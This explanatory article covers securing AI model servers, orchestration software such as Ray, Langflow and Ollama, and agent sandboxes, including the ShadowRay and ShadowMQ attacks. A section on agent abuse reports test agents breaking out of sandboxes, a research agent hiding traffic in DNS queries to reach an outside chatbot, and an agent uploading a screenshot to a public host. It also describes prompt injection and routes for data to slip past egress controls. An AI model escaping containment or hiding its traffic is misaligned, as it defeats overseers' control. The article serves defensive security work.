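# Securing AI model servers, orchestration software and agent sandboxes against abuse

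## The parts of an AI service and the controls between them

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. It needs ordinary software to receive questions, open web pages and run commands. One program loads the weights and computes answers, while others check who is asking, pass requests along and connect the model to documents, mailboxes and code. The weights and these programs together make up an AI service. As with any networked software, its security depends largely on who can reach each program, what the program may do, and what an intruder gains by taking it over.

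An important difference between AI services and older web services is that a model writes some of the code they run. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it can call tools and act on the results. It writes commands during a session and runs them immediately. *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, a 2026 trade-press article from Cloud Native Now, contrasts this with conventional applications, whose code, dependencies and permissions a team can review before anything runs. With an agent, the operator has to set limits on the code before it is written.

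### The path of a request

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test in her company's software. Her request first reaches a gateway, a program that passes requests on to several model providers. The gateway runs fairly conventional web code that checks the developer's API key (a long secret string that programs use as a password), charges the request to a budget and chooses a model. Every prompt and answer passes through the gateway in readable form. It also stores the company's paid keys for each provider, so an intruder who takes over the gateway can use them all.

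The gateway forwards the text to an inference server, the program that loads a model's weights and answers requests to it. This server runs numerical code on graphics processors (GPUs) and a good deal of other code that parses incoming text, images and model files. To keep the GPUs busy, it usually processes many people's requests at once, so its memory holds prompts from different people at the same time. It needs few credentials, typically a token for downloading weights and whatever it uses to connect to the other machines it works with. In larger installations, an orchestration layer starts the inference servers and distributes work among them. This software schedules jobs, routes requests and connects models to tools and data. It needs the authority to run programs on every machine it manages, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers than any single server.

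The agent's control program reads the text the model returns. If the text contains a tool request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the inference server. The loop ends when the model returns text with no tool request. The control program's code is fixed, but what it does at each step depends on the model's output. The program handles the developer's files and everything the tools return, including text written by strangers.

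An agent's sandbox also tends to have a lot of access. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a design for agent sandboxes, starts from what even a small coding job needs: a network, to install packages and call the model; credentials, usually a model API key and often a token for GitHub, where many companies keep their source code; and a way to hand back finished work. But data can leave over the network, the agent can send anyone any credential it can read, and the returned work can alter files that nobody reviews, such as the scripts that build and publish the company's software.

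An agent takes some of its actions through a tool server, a program that offers actions such as reading mail. Tool servers often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for describing and calling these actions. A tool server runs its own developer's code and holds its own credential, such as one for the mailbox. When it receives a correctly formed call from the agent, it has no good way to check whether the user wanted that action.

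Other actions are commands, which run in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files, networks and system functions a program can reach. A copy of the company's code, newly downloaded packages and code the model has just written all run there together. The sandbox should hold no credentials, but people often put some in because the job needs them.

*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) gives an example of how access can be divided among three agents and the inference server they share on one rented machine with eight GPUs. The server, Ollama, runs the models for all three agents and holds model files but no key to any other system. Each agent has a password or access token for the chat server where the agents talk to people and each other. One agent, PicoClaw, also keeps a GitHub token in its configuration file to look up repositories and review a proposed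 code change. For another, Hermes Agent, Perot and Chen moved the web browser and code execution into separate sandboxes, so that code the agent writes does not run beside the process that keeps its tokens. They switched off authentication in parts of the demonstration and warn readers not to do so in a real deployment.

Industrial-scale systems have more components in the chain. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, with about 380,000 sandboxes open at once in a single unit of about 160 machines. A request for a new sandbox goes first to an identity service, which checks the caller and its permissions. A placement program then picks a machine with spare capacity, and an API server forwards the request to that machine, which creates the sandbox. Later commands also pass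 through the API server, and usually through a proxy that serves only that sandbox. The training code runs on trusted GPU servers, while the sandboxes run untrusted code and may reach outside networks, so DeepSeek separates the two networks. According to the company, the API server is the only permitted path between them, so code in a sandbox would have to attack that server to reach the GPU servers.

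### Who might abuse the chain

An outsider has a network connection to the service but no account. They look for a server that accepts requests from anyone, or for a flaw that allows remote code execution, which means running their own commands on another machine over a network. The natural defences are requiring authentication and fixing flaws quickly.

Authentication lets in other customers on the same hardware because they have valid accounts. Providers mix customers on one machine for economic reasons. On Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand, a server may have a terabyte of memory while a customer's function may use 128 megabytes, so filling one machine can take 8,000 functions (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020). How far a flaw reaches depends on how the provider separates these customers. According to *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*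 (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020), Amazon's cloud at one time gave each customer a separate virtual machine, whereas Microsoft's Azure ran several customers' functions on one operating-system kernel. A kernel bug could therefore expose one customer to another on Azure but not on Amazon's service.

An agent misled by prompt injection is a different case, because the attacker never accesses the machine directly. Prompt injection is text in a document or web page that a model follows as if it were an instruction. A coding agent reads project descriptions, bug reports, web pages and tool output, and Ghosh points out that someone other than the user often wrote them. If the agent follows injected text, it misuses access that its user properly gave it.

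A model may also exceed its task without an attacker's involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke out of their sandboxes during a security evaluation. In September, according to Ghosh, the company reported that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in DNS queries, the lookups that turn names into network addresses. Most cases are more mundane. When Perot and Chen asked one of their agents for a screenshot, the chat window couldn't display it, so the agent uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. The screenshot showed a public website, so the upload did no harm, but it would have been a leak if the screenshot had shown an internal document.

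A sandbox can be designed in much the same way whether an agent misbehaves because of injected text or of its own accord, and Ghosh assumes that everything inside is hostile. The cause does matter for the rest of the chain. Filtering suspicious documents, for example, may reduce injection, but it won't stop a model from finding a forbidden shortcut by itself.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

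The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and the network, and programs get access to them through system calls, of which Linux has more than 350. A program that exploits a bug in one system call may be able to take over the kernel, and with it everything on the machine. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel untrusted code can reach.

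A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel. Linux builds it from several mechanisms. Namespaces give the group its own view of the system, so its processes cannot see or address the files, processes and network interfaces of others. Control groups limit how much processor time and memory it can use. System-call filters block calls to the kernel that the group should not need. Agache and colleagues consider the filter the most important of these for security, but say it forces a trade-off between security and compatibility. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A filter tight enough to protect the kernel will break much ordinary software, so operators tend to leave it loose.

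A container shares its host's entire kernel, including the kernel's file systems and its cache of recently read files. The developers of gVisor, a rival design, describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a product to promote, but they are right that sharing a kernel exposes the host. The software that sets up containers has also had flaws.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its central component, the Sentry, is a reimplementation of much of Linux in the memory-safe language Go, and it runs on the host as an ordinary program with few rights. When code in the sandbox makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry answers. If the code asks for its own process number, for instance, the Sentry looks the number up in its private table and the host's kernel never learns of the question. Some requests do need the host, and for these the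 Sentry makes system calls of its own from a short permitted list, without passing on the arguments that the untrusted code chose. A separate helper process opens files on its behalf. An attacker who wants the host has to defeat the Sentry first and then the Linux kernel, and the two have no code in common.

The host still schedules a gVisor sandbox's threads, manages its physical memory, carries its network packets and enforces its resource limits, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*. gVisor is not designed to stop hardware attacks, which its *Security Model* leaves to the host, or attacks on services elsewhere on the network. The *Security Model* warns that an attacker who can exploit such a service does not need to escape through the kernel.

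Firecracker uses a slimmed-down form of virtualization, an older approach. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and processor features keep this guest kernel separate from the host's. The design treats the guest kernel as untrusted too, so the untrusted code can alter it freely. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, emulates the hardware. The usual monitor, QEMU, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and emulates over 40 devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines and emulates little more than a network card, a disk and a serial port, so there is less in it to attack. Agache and colleagues call the result a microVM. Each microVM runs in its own Firecracker process, and a wrapper called the jailer confines that process with namespaces and a system-call filter in case a guest takes over the monitor. Besides Lambda, hosted agent platforms such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox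 use microVMs, according to *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxing coding agents on Apple computers.

A Firecracker microVM also depends on the host's Linux kernel, which provides virtualization through KVM and handles scheduling, memory management, disk access and virtual network interfaces. Firecracker's developers chose this design because they trusted Linux's well-tested components, and their own staff's knowledge of them, more than anything new they could write. They accept that it increases the amount of code that security depends on.

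With all of these methods, sandboxes still share a processor. Side-channel attacks can therefore infer another sandbox's secrets from traces such as the timing of memory access, without making a forbidden system call. For hosts with many customers, Agache and colleagues advise turning off the feature that lets two threads share one processor core, not merging identical memory pages, and avoiding shared files. These measures reduce capacity. Huang and colleagues list memory sharing among the techniques that let DeepSeek run so many sandboxes on each machine, which is easier to justify when every sandbox belongs to the same company.

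GPUs make inference servers harder to isolate. When AWS, Amazon's cloud division, introduced Firecracker, it did not support GPUs or other accelerators and could not give a guest virtual machine direct access to physical devices. gVisor can give a sandbox access to GPUs, which is how Perot and Chen run Ollama, but the sandboxed program can then still reach the GPU driver on the host.

The available measurements of exposure and cost are several years old, and they come from different experiments:

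| | Linux container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls the host will accept, of about 350 (Anjali and colleagues) | all but 44 | 53, or 68 with host networking | 36 |
| Lines of host kernel code run during four benchmarks (Anjali and colleagues) | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
| Time | 1.01 s to create and remove | 1.12 to 1.18 s to create and remove | under 125 ms to start |
| Added memory per sandbox | no second kernel to hold | 15 MB by design | about 3 MB, without the guest's kernel |

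The times for containers and gVisor, and the design figure for gVisor's memory, come from *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). The Firecracker figures come from Agache and colleagues. The start-up times measure different things, so they don't show that a microVM starts eight times faster than a container. Young and colleagues timed the whole cycle through Docker, the usual program for managing containers, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up overhead to Docker itself. The Firecracker time depends on a stripped-down kernel, and an ordinary Ubuntu kernel adds another 900 milliseconds. The 3 megabytes cover only the monitor, while the guest's kernel uses part of the memory that the customer has already reserved. DeepSeek's experience is perhaps a better guide to the overhead in practice. One of its machines holds up to 3,200 containers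 but only 800 microVMs, although the jobs that get a microVM may well be heavier.

Operators can hide the start-up time by preparing sandboxes in advance. Lambda keeps a small pool of microVMs running because even 125 milliseconds is too long for a waiting user. Google Cloud does much the same for agents, using gVisor sandboxes on its managed version of Kubernetes, software that runs and manages containers across a cluster of machines. Google says it can hand out 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, with 90% of them ready within 200 milliseconds. InfoQ (2026) describes gVisor as the technology that also secures Google's Gemini model. The slowdown while a sandbox is running is harder to hide. Young and colleagues found in 2019 that opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long under gVisor as in a container. The software has changed a lot since then, but gVisor's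 *Production guide* still tells users to expect slower disk-heavy and network-heavy work and almost no slowdown in pure computation.

The kernel-code counts in the table seem at odds with the system-call counts. Ordinary Linux programs with no isolation ran 63,163 lines of kernel code in the same benchmarks, fewer than any of the isolated ones, so isolation seems to have exercised more of the kernel it was supposed to protect. These counts are an incomplete guide to risk, partly because the benchmarks record only the code that well-behaved programs run, whereas attackers look for rarely used code. Agache and colleagues cite earlier work that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, the kind a virtual machine monitor mostly relies on. The number of permitted system calls is therefore probably a better guide, and it is far lower for gVisor and Firecracker than for containers. There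 is little evidence for ranking gVisor against Firecracker. gVisor's developers decline to rank their design against virtual machines and say that the comparison depends on what the host exposes in each case.

### Permissions, credentials, exits and records

Least privilege means giving each program or user only the permissions its task needs. The jailer around Firecracker and the separate sandbox for Hermes Agent's code are examples. In a version that Huang and colleagues describe for agents that manage other agents, an agent may create a sub-project and pass on part of its own rights and quota, but it can never grant a permission it does not hold. Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because their tasks are open-ended. Someone who asks an agent to "fix the build" cannot say beforehand which systems it will need, and will be tempted to grant access to everything it might need.

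A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, and the program that uses it has to obtain a new one. A key copied into a log file or stolen from a backup therefore soon becomes useless, even if nobody noticed. Expiry protects much less against an intruder who is still inside the program that renews the credential. Programs on cloud machines commonly get such credentials from a metadata service, an internal address that software on the machine can query, and code that can reach this address may be able to fetch a new credential each time the old one expires. Sandboxes can be short-lived for the same reason. Lambda discards each environment after at most 12 hours, along with anything an intruder may have left there.

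Egress control limits which outside addresses a workload may contact. DeepSeek sets these rules for each sandbox, so a job may, for instance, download Python packages but not JavaScript ones. The usual method is a list of permitted names, and Ghosh describes its known weaknesses. DNS lookups can carry data out even when every other connection fails. A harmless-looking name may lead to an internal address such as the metadata service, which allows server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker choose which addresses a server fetches. A name's address can change between the check and the connection, or a connection can declare one destination and then request another. Ghosh therefore gives the microVM no network card. Instead, a proxy on the host looks up each name once, refuses internal addresses even if the list permits them, and connects to the exact address it checked. A destination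 that is not on the list waits up to two minutes for a person's approval. The system passes all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but its developer wrote them, and it is a first version that does not yet use Firecracker's jailer.

Even a flawless list of permitted destinations can let data reach places that are not on it. Some permitted destinations, such as the public Go module proxy, fetch material on a caller's behalf and can relay data onwards. Data may also get out through an internal service that the sandbox is allowed to use, if that service can reach the internet.

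Monitoring means recording and examining what a workload does, so that somebody can step in or at least reconstruct events later. The recorder's location matters because whoever controls a sandbox can tamper with a log kept inside it. gVisor can observe a program's system calls from the Sentry, which is outside that program, and offers this as a way to detect that an intruder has taken the program over. Ghosh's design places the recorder outside the microVM, signs every decision to let something in or out, and stops the sandbox if a required record cannot be saved. The record omits anything that happens entirely inside the microVM, and a valid signature proves only that nobody altered the record, so the job may still have been harmful. Monitoring that cannot block an action before it takes effect can raise an alarm only after the data have left.

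### Why isolation cannot contain a credential

gVisor and microVMs control only the boundary between a program and its host. A credential is designed to work across that boundary, because it gives the program access to other systems. gVisor's developers write that an attacker who takes over a web application inside the sandbox still has whatever access the sandbox has, so they recommend separate sandboxes for separate customers. They give a trusted database as an example of a workload that gains little from a sandbox, because the users' data are already inside and an attacker can steal them without breaking out.

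The same reasoning applies to the developer and her failing test. Suppose her agent runs in a well-made microVM and holds a GitHub token that can write to all of the company's repositories. It reads a bug report in which a stranger has planted instructions, and it follows them. It might copy private code to a public repository, or change the script that builds and publishes the company's product. The build system, which runs on another machine and has further credentials, would then run the stranger's commands. The agent doesn't need to attack a kernel to do any of this. The egress rules allow the traffic because the job needs GitHub, and GitHub accepts the requests because the token is valid.

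One remedy is to keep the credential outside the sandbox. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents, according to Cloud Native Now, send outbound traffic through a proxy on the host machine, which adds the credential to authorized requests so that the agent never has it. Ghosh's system puts a meaningless placeholder in the microVM, and the proxy replaces it with the real value only for the credential's intended destination host and only in the part of the request where it belongs. Because the agent cannot read the credential, it cannot steal it by posting it on a website or keeping it for later.

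It does not prevent misuse during the job. The proxy adds the real token to any request to a permitted host, even a harmful one, and Ghosh states that the system does not judge what that host receives. The damage depends on what the token allows. If the token can only read one repository, the planted instructions in the bug report could at worst expose that repository. The fix would come back as a proposed change, and a person or a separate program would have to accept it, file by file, before anything else ran it.

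## Ray, Langflow and Ollama servers that accepted work from anyone

Attackers did not need credentials to use many AI servers, because the software accepted work from anyone who could connect to it. The best-documented case is Ray, an open-source orchestration layer that spreads Python programs over many machines. Its developer, Anyscale, says Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it.

Companies use Ray when a model or a training run is too large for one machine. A Ray cluster has a head node, which keeps track of the work, and worker nodes, which do most of it. A developer sends the head node a job through the Jobs API, which shares a network port with Ray's web dashboard. The job is essentially a Python or shell command, and Ray runs it on machines with free processors or GPUs. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, written for Anyscale, that Ray is designed to execute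 the code people submit.

Until November 2025, the open-source version of Ray had no way of checking who had submitted a job. Anyone who could connect to its dashboard could therefore execute code remotely without exploiting a programming error, as an outsider must with most software.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four in version 2.8.1. The fifth, the missing login on the Jobs API, is CVE-2023-48022 in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces the catalogue text, which includes Anyscale's objection that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside "a strictly controlled network environment".

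This objection has a reasonable technical basis. A permitted job can do almost anything on the machines where it runs, so the boundary that protects everything else has to be outside the cluster, in firewalls and private networks. Ray's documentation told operators to build that boundary themselves. But according to Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, Anyscale also regarded the missing login as technical debt and planned to add one later, so it presumably saw some value in having one. Oligo says Anyscale postponed the work because it was complex and might break existing installations.

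Oligo Security found published deployment templates, and an official guide for Kubernetes, that made Ray's dashboard listen on all of a machine's network interfaces. This can expose the dashboard to the whole internet unless a firewall blocks access. The industry experts Oligo's staff spoke to about the problem did not know that the dashboard included an interface for running jobs.

The dispute made the problem harder to notice, because the CVE programme marks such entries "disputed" without taking a side, and many scanning tools skip them. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list this one at first but did by late 2025. There was also no patched version to install. A company could run the newest release of Ray and get a clean report from its scanner while its cluster still accepted work from strangers.

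### What the attackers did with the clusters

In March 2024 Oligo Security described a campaign against exposed clusters and named it ShadowRay. Its researchers found thousands of exposed servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, each of which usually contained several machines. The earliest intrusion they could date was on 5 September 2023, before the public argument about the flaw began. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used reference on attackers' methods, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors, but it relies on Oligo's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

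Ray's job history on the compromised clusters still showed the attackers' commands, which are good evidence that they copied files of password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords. The machines also held production database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. For most of these, the evidence shows only that attackers could have taken them. One component had administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. An intruder could have read customer records, replaced a company's published models or run up its OpenAI bill. There is also a market for stolen model access.

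The attackers used the GPUs mainly to mine cryptocurrency. One attacker ranked 148th out of 3,216 miners in a shared mining pool. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power involved were worth almost a billion dollars. That estimate includes everything that might have been compromised, apparently priced at cloud rental rates, so it is a poor guide to what the attackers earned or the victims lost.

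Different attackers then ran a second campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), also writing for Oligo, report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that they found it in early November 2025 and that it may have been running since September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster, so they needed no further flaw to spread between machines. They then used the captured clusters to find and attack other open Ray servers on the internet. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a project on GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab removed the project on 5 November, and five days later the attackers were using GitHub instead. When GitHub blocked their account, they had a new one within two hours.

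The attackers again used the machines mainly for mining, but this time they took more care to hide it. They typically used about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. On one cluster with expensive Nvidia A100 GPUs, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while a hidden miner was using the GPUs. Rival groups competing for the same machines shut down each other's miners and sometimes the owner's jobs. The attackers also ran a tool for knocking websites offline.

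The attackers copied credentials that gave full control of a company's production database. Another server was connected to a network drive with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could reach this archive, but not that anyone downloaded it. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Lumelsky and Elbaz also conclude from the comments and layout of the attack code that a language model wrote parts of it. That is plausible, but it made little difference to the victims because the first step of the attack was so easy.

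Oligo sells protection against attacks like these, but another security company has also seen them. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) draws on data from TXOne Networks and reports that several established botnet families, groups of hijacked machines under common control, had begun to exploit the same flaw.

### How many Ray servers were exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000 in November 2025, and elsewhere in the same article at over 200,000. Both figures come from Shodan, a search engine that connects to addresses across the internet and records which software responds. A response that looks like a Ray dashboard does not prove that a real company is using the server or that it will run a stranger's job. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote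 that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised, but gave no number.

The growth is just as uncertain. The article compares the 230,000 with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, but one of its chart captions gives a tenfold increase, which would imply a starting figure of more than 20,000. The 230,000 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the number of open clusters. The hundreds of compromised clusters that Oligo found in 2024 are a much firmer minimum.

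Even so, the figures count against Anyscale's position. If nine in ten of the servers were decoys, about 23,000 real ones would remain. Anyscale's argument depends on Ray being safe on a closed network and on operators putting it on one. The ShadowRay attacks don't contradict the first assumption, because the victims' clusters were open to the internet, but they show that the second is false for many operators, including some with a thousand machines and presumably a security team.

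A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, undermined the first assumption as well by letting attackers reach Ray on a developer's laptop, even if the laptop accepted no connections from outside. The developer only had to visit a malicious web page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, in Firefox or Safari. A script on the page then sent commands to Ray from the browser, which was already inside the firewall. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, but scripts in Firefox and Safari could change that header.

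Anyscale fixed this flaw in November 2025. On 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam recommends a tight network boundary, because every machine inside it is in effect authorized to submit work. One infected laptop on the office network can therefore be enough to take over a cluster.

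### Ray's login, from optional to default

On 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its second account, Anyscale announced a login for open-source Ray. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) acknowledged that Ray had until then enforced no authentication between a user's browser and the dashboard. The login uses a secret token that every machine in the cluster and every user's program must send with each request, and Ray drops requests without it.

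Saglam described the feature as "opt-out", but it arrived switched off, and operators had to turn it on. The security company VulnCheck published this default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a severity of 9.3. The CVE programme withdrew the entry in December. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the reasons were that the report did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that it conflicted with the 2023 entry. Anyscale won the formal argument, but over the following year Ray's developers moved towards the default that the researchers had asked for:

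| Ray version | Release | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | | None built in |
| 2.52.0 | 26 November 2025 | Available, but off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59.0 | 2 October 2026 | On when a script starts a new cluster on its own machine. When a person starts a head node by command, on only if a token already exists |
| 2.61 | Not yet out in late November 2026 | On for every cluster unless the operator turns it off |

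The details in the last two rows come from Ray's documentation for its current and coming versions. In the coming version, a head node will not start without a token. At the end of November 2026, the newest version on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, was 2.60.1. Ray therefore offers a login to everyone but does not yet require one on clusters of several machines, the kind ShadowRay's attackers valued most.

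The new default will also take time to spread. In figures from late October 2026, pepy.tech's *ray* shows that the eight most downloaded versions over the previous quarter were all between 2.53 and 2.58 and together made up just over half of all downloads. All eight leave the login off unless the operator turns it on. Automated builds inflate download counts, so they are at best a rough guide to what people are running. Oligo counted exposed servers before the login was introduced, so its count cannot show whether the login has helped.

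The login is also fairly basic. The whole cluster shares one token, which never expires and is stored in a plain text file. Anyone who can watch an unencrypted connection can read it. Ray's security policy states that Ray has no access controls to separate developers on a cluster, so whoever holds the token can do everything. According to the policy, the token supplements a controlled network but doesn't replace it.

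Other suppliers have shown that safer defaults are practical. Red Hat reports that its OpenShift AI platform automatically applies network isolation and authentication to any Ray cluster customers create on it. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*, the TorchServe inference server switched to requiring a token by default. TorchServe is no longer actively maintained.

### Langflow and Ollama

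Langflow is a program for building agents and other AI workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. Some blocks contain Python code written by users, so Langflow, like Ray, is meant to run submitted code. The flaw CVE-2025-3248 was in an endpoint (a web address on the server that performs one function) that checked this code for errors. The check executed parts of the code, and the endpoint did not require a login. Nobody disputed that this was a mistake, and version 1.3.0 added a login requirement. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025.

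A similar flaw, CVE-2026-33017, became public in March 2026. The affected endpoint deliberately required no login because it served workflows that their owners had chosen to share with the public. But a visitor could submit a workflow containing their own code, and the server would run it instead of the shared one. The earlier fix had protected another endpoint that allowed the same thing but left this one open. The security company Sysdig reported the first attacks within about 20 hours of disclosure.

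A stranger can abuse Ollama, the inference server in Perot and Chen's demonstration, without running any code. Its interface has no login of its own, so anyone who can connect can send prompts to the model and use the owner's GPU and electricity. They can also delete models or download new ones. Any usage limits and content filters the owner has set up are usually in other software, which the stranger bypasses.

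In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries. The total includes every distinct host that answered at any time during 293 days of scanning, so fewer were open on any given day. A core of roughly 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the sightings. Nearly half of all the hosts offered models that can produce tool requests, but a stranger could use them to act on other systems only if the owner had also connected a program that carries out such requests.

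### What a login, a private network and a safe default would have prevented

Requiring a login would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns at the first step. Ray's Kubernetes guide includes a test for this, in which operators send a job without a token and the cluster rejects it. A login would also have blocked the browser attack, because a malicious page cannot read the token, and kept strangers off the Ollama hosts. It would not have helped with Langflow's second flaw, because that endpoint was intentionally public. It also does not protect a Ray cluster from someone who has stolen the token.

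A private network would have kept strangers on the internet from reaching any of these servers, including Langflow's public endpoint. But it does not protect against an infected machine on the same network, and it did not protect developers from a web page in their own browsers. So many operators probably did without one because a dashboard that is open to the internet is easier to use from home.

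A safe default mostly helps operators who never read the security documentation, and how much it helps depends on which setting it covers. Ollama's standard installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many thousands of owners changed that setting, usually to use the model from another device, and had no login to protect the server. Ray 2.61 is designed to still require a login when an operator opens the cluster to the internet. Turning the login off requires a separate setting and produces a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it.

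## Inference servers that ran attackers' code

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found ways to run their own commands on several of the most widely used inference servers. Unlike Ray and Langflow, which exist to run code that users submit, an inference server only has to answer requests, so a stranger who reaches one should at worst be able to waste its owner's GPU time. Some attacks used the messages that a server's own processes send each other, and others used a video or a template in a model file. On another server, LMDeploy, a stranger could choose which addresses the server fetched.

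### Messages between a server's processes

A large model's weights often do not fit into one GPU's memory, so the server divides them among several GPUs and sometimes several machines. Open-source servers such as vLLM and SGLang typically run one process that receives requests, another that groups requests to compute together, and a worker process for each GPU. In larger installations, one group of machines may process the prompts, a second may generate the answers, and a third may convert images into numbers that the model can use.

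These processes constantly exchange messages, many of them through ZeroMQ, a library for fast communication between programs. Messages between processes on the same machine can stay on that machine, but to receive messages from another machine, a process has to open a network port. ZeroMQ then accepts messages from any program that can connect, unless the process's developers add a check.

The messages contain Python objects, such as a batch of requests, which the sender converts into bytes and the receiver rebuilds. Python's built-in format for this is pickle. A pickle consists of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can make the receiver call a named function with given arguments. JSON, by contrast, can describe only data, such as numbers, text and lists. Legitimate objects need these function calls, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands.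 The receiver makes the call while loading the message, so inspecting the result afterwards is too late. Security researchers call this class of flaw unsafe deserialization.

An API key doesn't block these messages, because the server checks keys on its web interface and the messages go to a different port that only the server's own processes are supposed to use.

### ShadowMQ

Oligo Security, which had discovered the ShadowRay campaigns, came across this combination in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on Meta's Llama models. A ZeroMQ port there unpickled messages from anyone who could reach it. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, describes how its researchers then found the same unsafe pattern in five other projects:

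| Project | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: JSON instead of pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: a newer engine without the flaw as the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: a check that the message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: msgpack, a compact data format, instead of pickle |
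| SGLang | No CVE number at the time | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No CVE number at the time | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

The evidence for copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo says Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no similar evidence that Meta's or NVIDIA's code was copied, and their developers may have independently chosen the same convenient function, which receives a ZeroMQ message and unpickles it in one step. Oligo complains that documentation rarely warns about such functions.

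A fix to vLLM doesn't reach code that other projects have copied from it. A scanner can flag an outdated vLLM package by its version number, but pasted code has no version number, so somebody has to recognize it. vLLM's own fix was also limited, because changing the default engine presumably left the flaw in place for anyone who kept using the old one.

Oligo showed that it could run its own commands on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, but it did not report any real attacks. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly part of working inference servers. Oligo searched for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends at the start of a connection. Plenty of software unrelated to AI also uses ZeroMQ, so the count does not measure how many inference servers were exposed. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. The wide gap is unsurprising because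 the flaw is far more serious if strangers can reach the port than if only the server's own machines can.

### SGLang after ShadowMQ

SGLang's record over the following months shows how hard pickle is to remove once a server depends on it. According to Oligo, the project's GitHub page lists xAI, LinkedIn, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among its users, though the list doesn't show how they have set it up.

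In March 2026 Orca Security published two more SGLang flaws, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060. Both were in ports that unpickled messages from any sender. The ports were open only if the operator had turned on multimodal generation, which produces images and video, or image encoding on separate machines. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and software makers, adds that an attacker would need to know the port number and be able to connect to it.

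According to Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, whose researchers found the same flaw independently, SGLang opened the first of these ports on all of the machine's network interfaces, whatever address the operator had chosen for the server, so even a careful operator could have missed it. For the second flaw, *PYSEC-2026-537* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, lists a fix in version 0.5.10.

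In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported the same mistake elsewhere in the program, on a port that belongs to an optional backup feature for models split across many GPUs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14890* lists every version up to 0.5.14 as affected.

Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws. One let attackers bypass a filter meant to make pickle safe. The filter used a denylist, which names what a message may not load. Python and its libraries contain thousands of functions, many of which can run commands indirectly, and the list missed some of them. A denylist for pickle will probably always be incomplete, because each newly installed library adds functions that nobody has reviewed.

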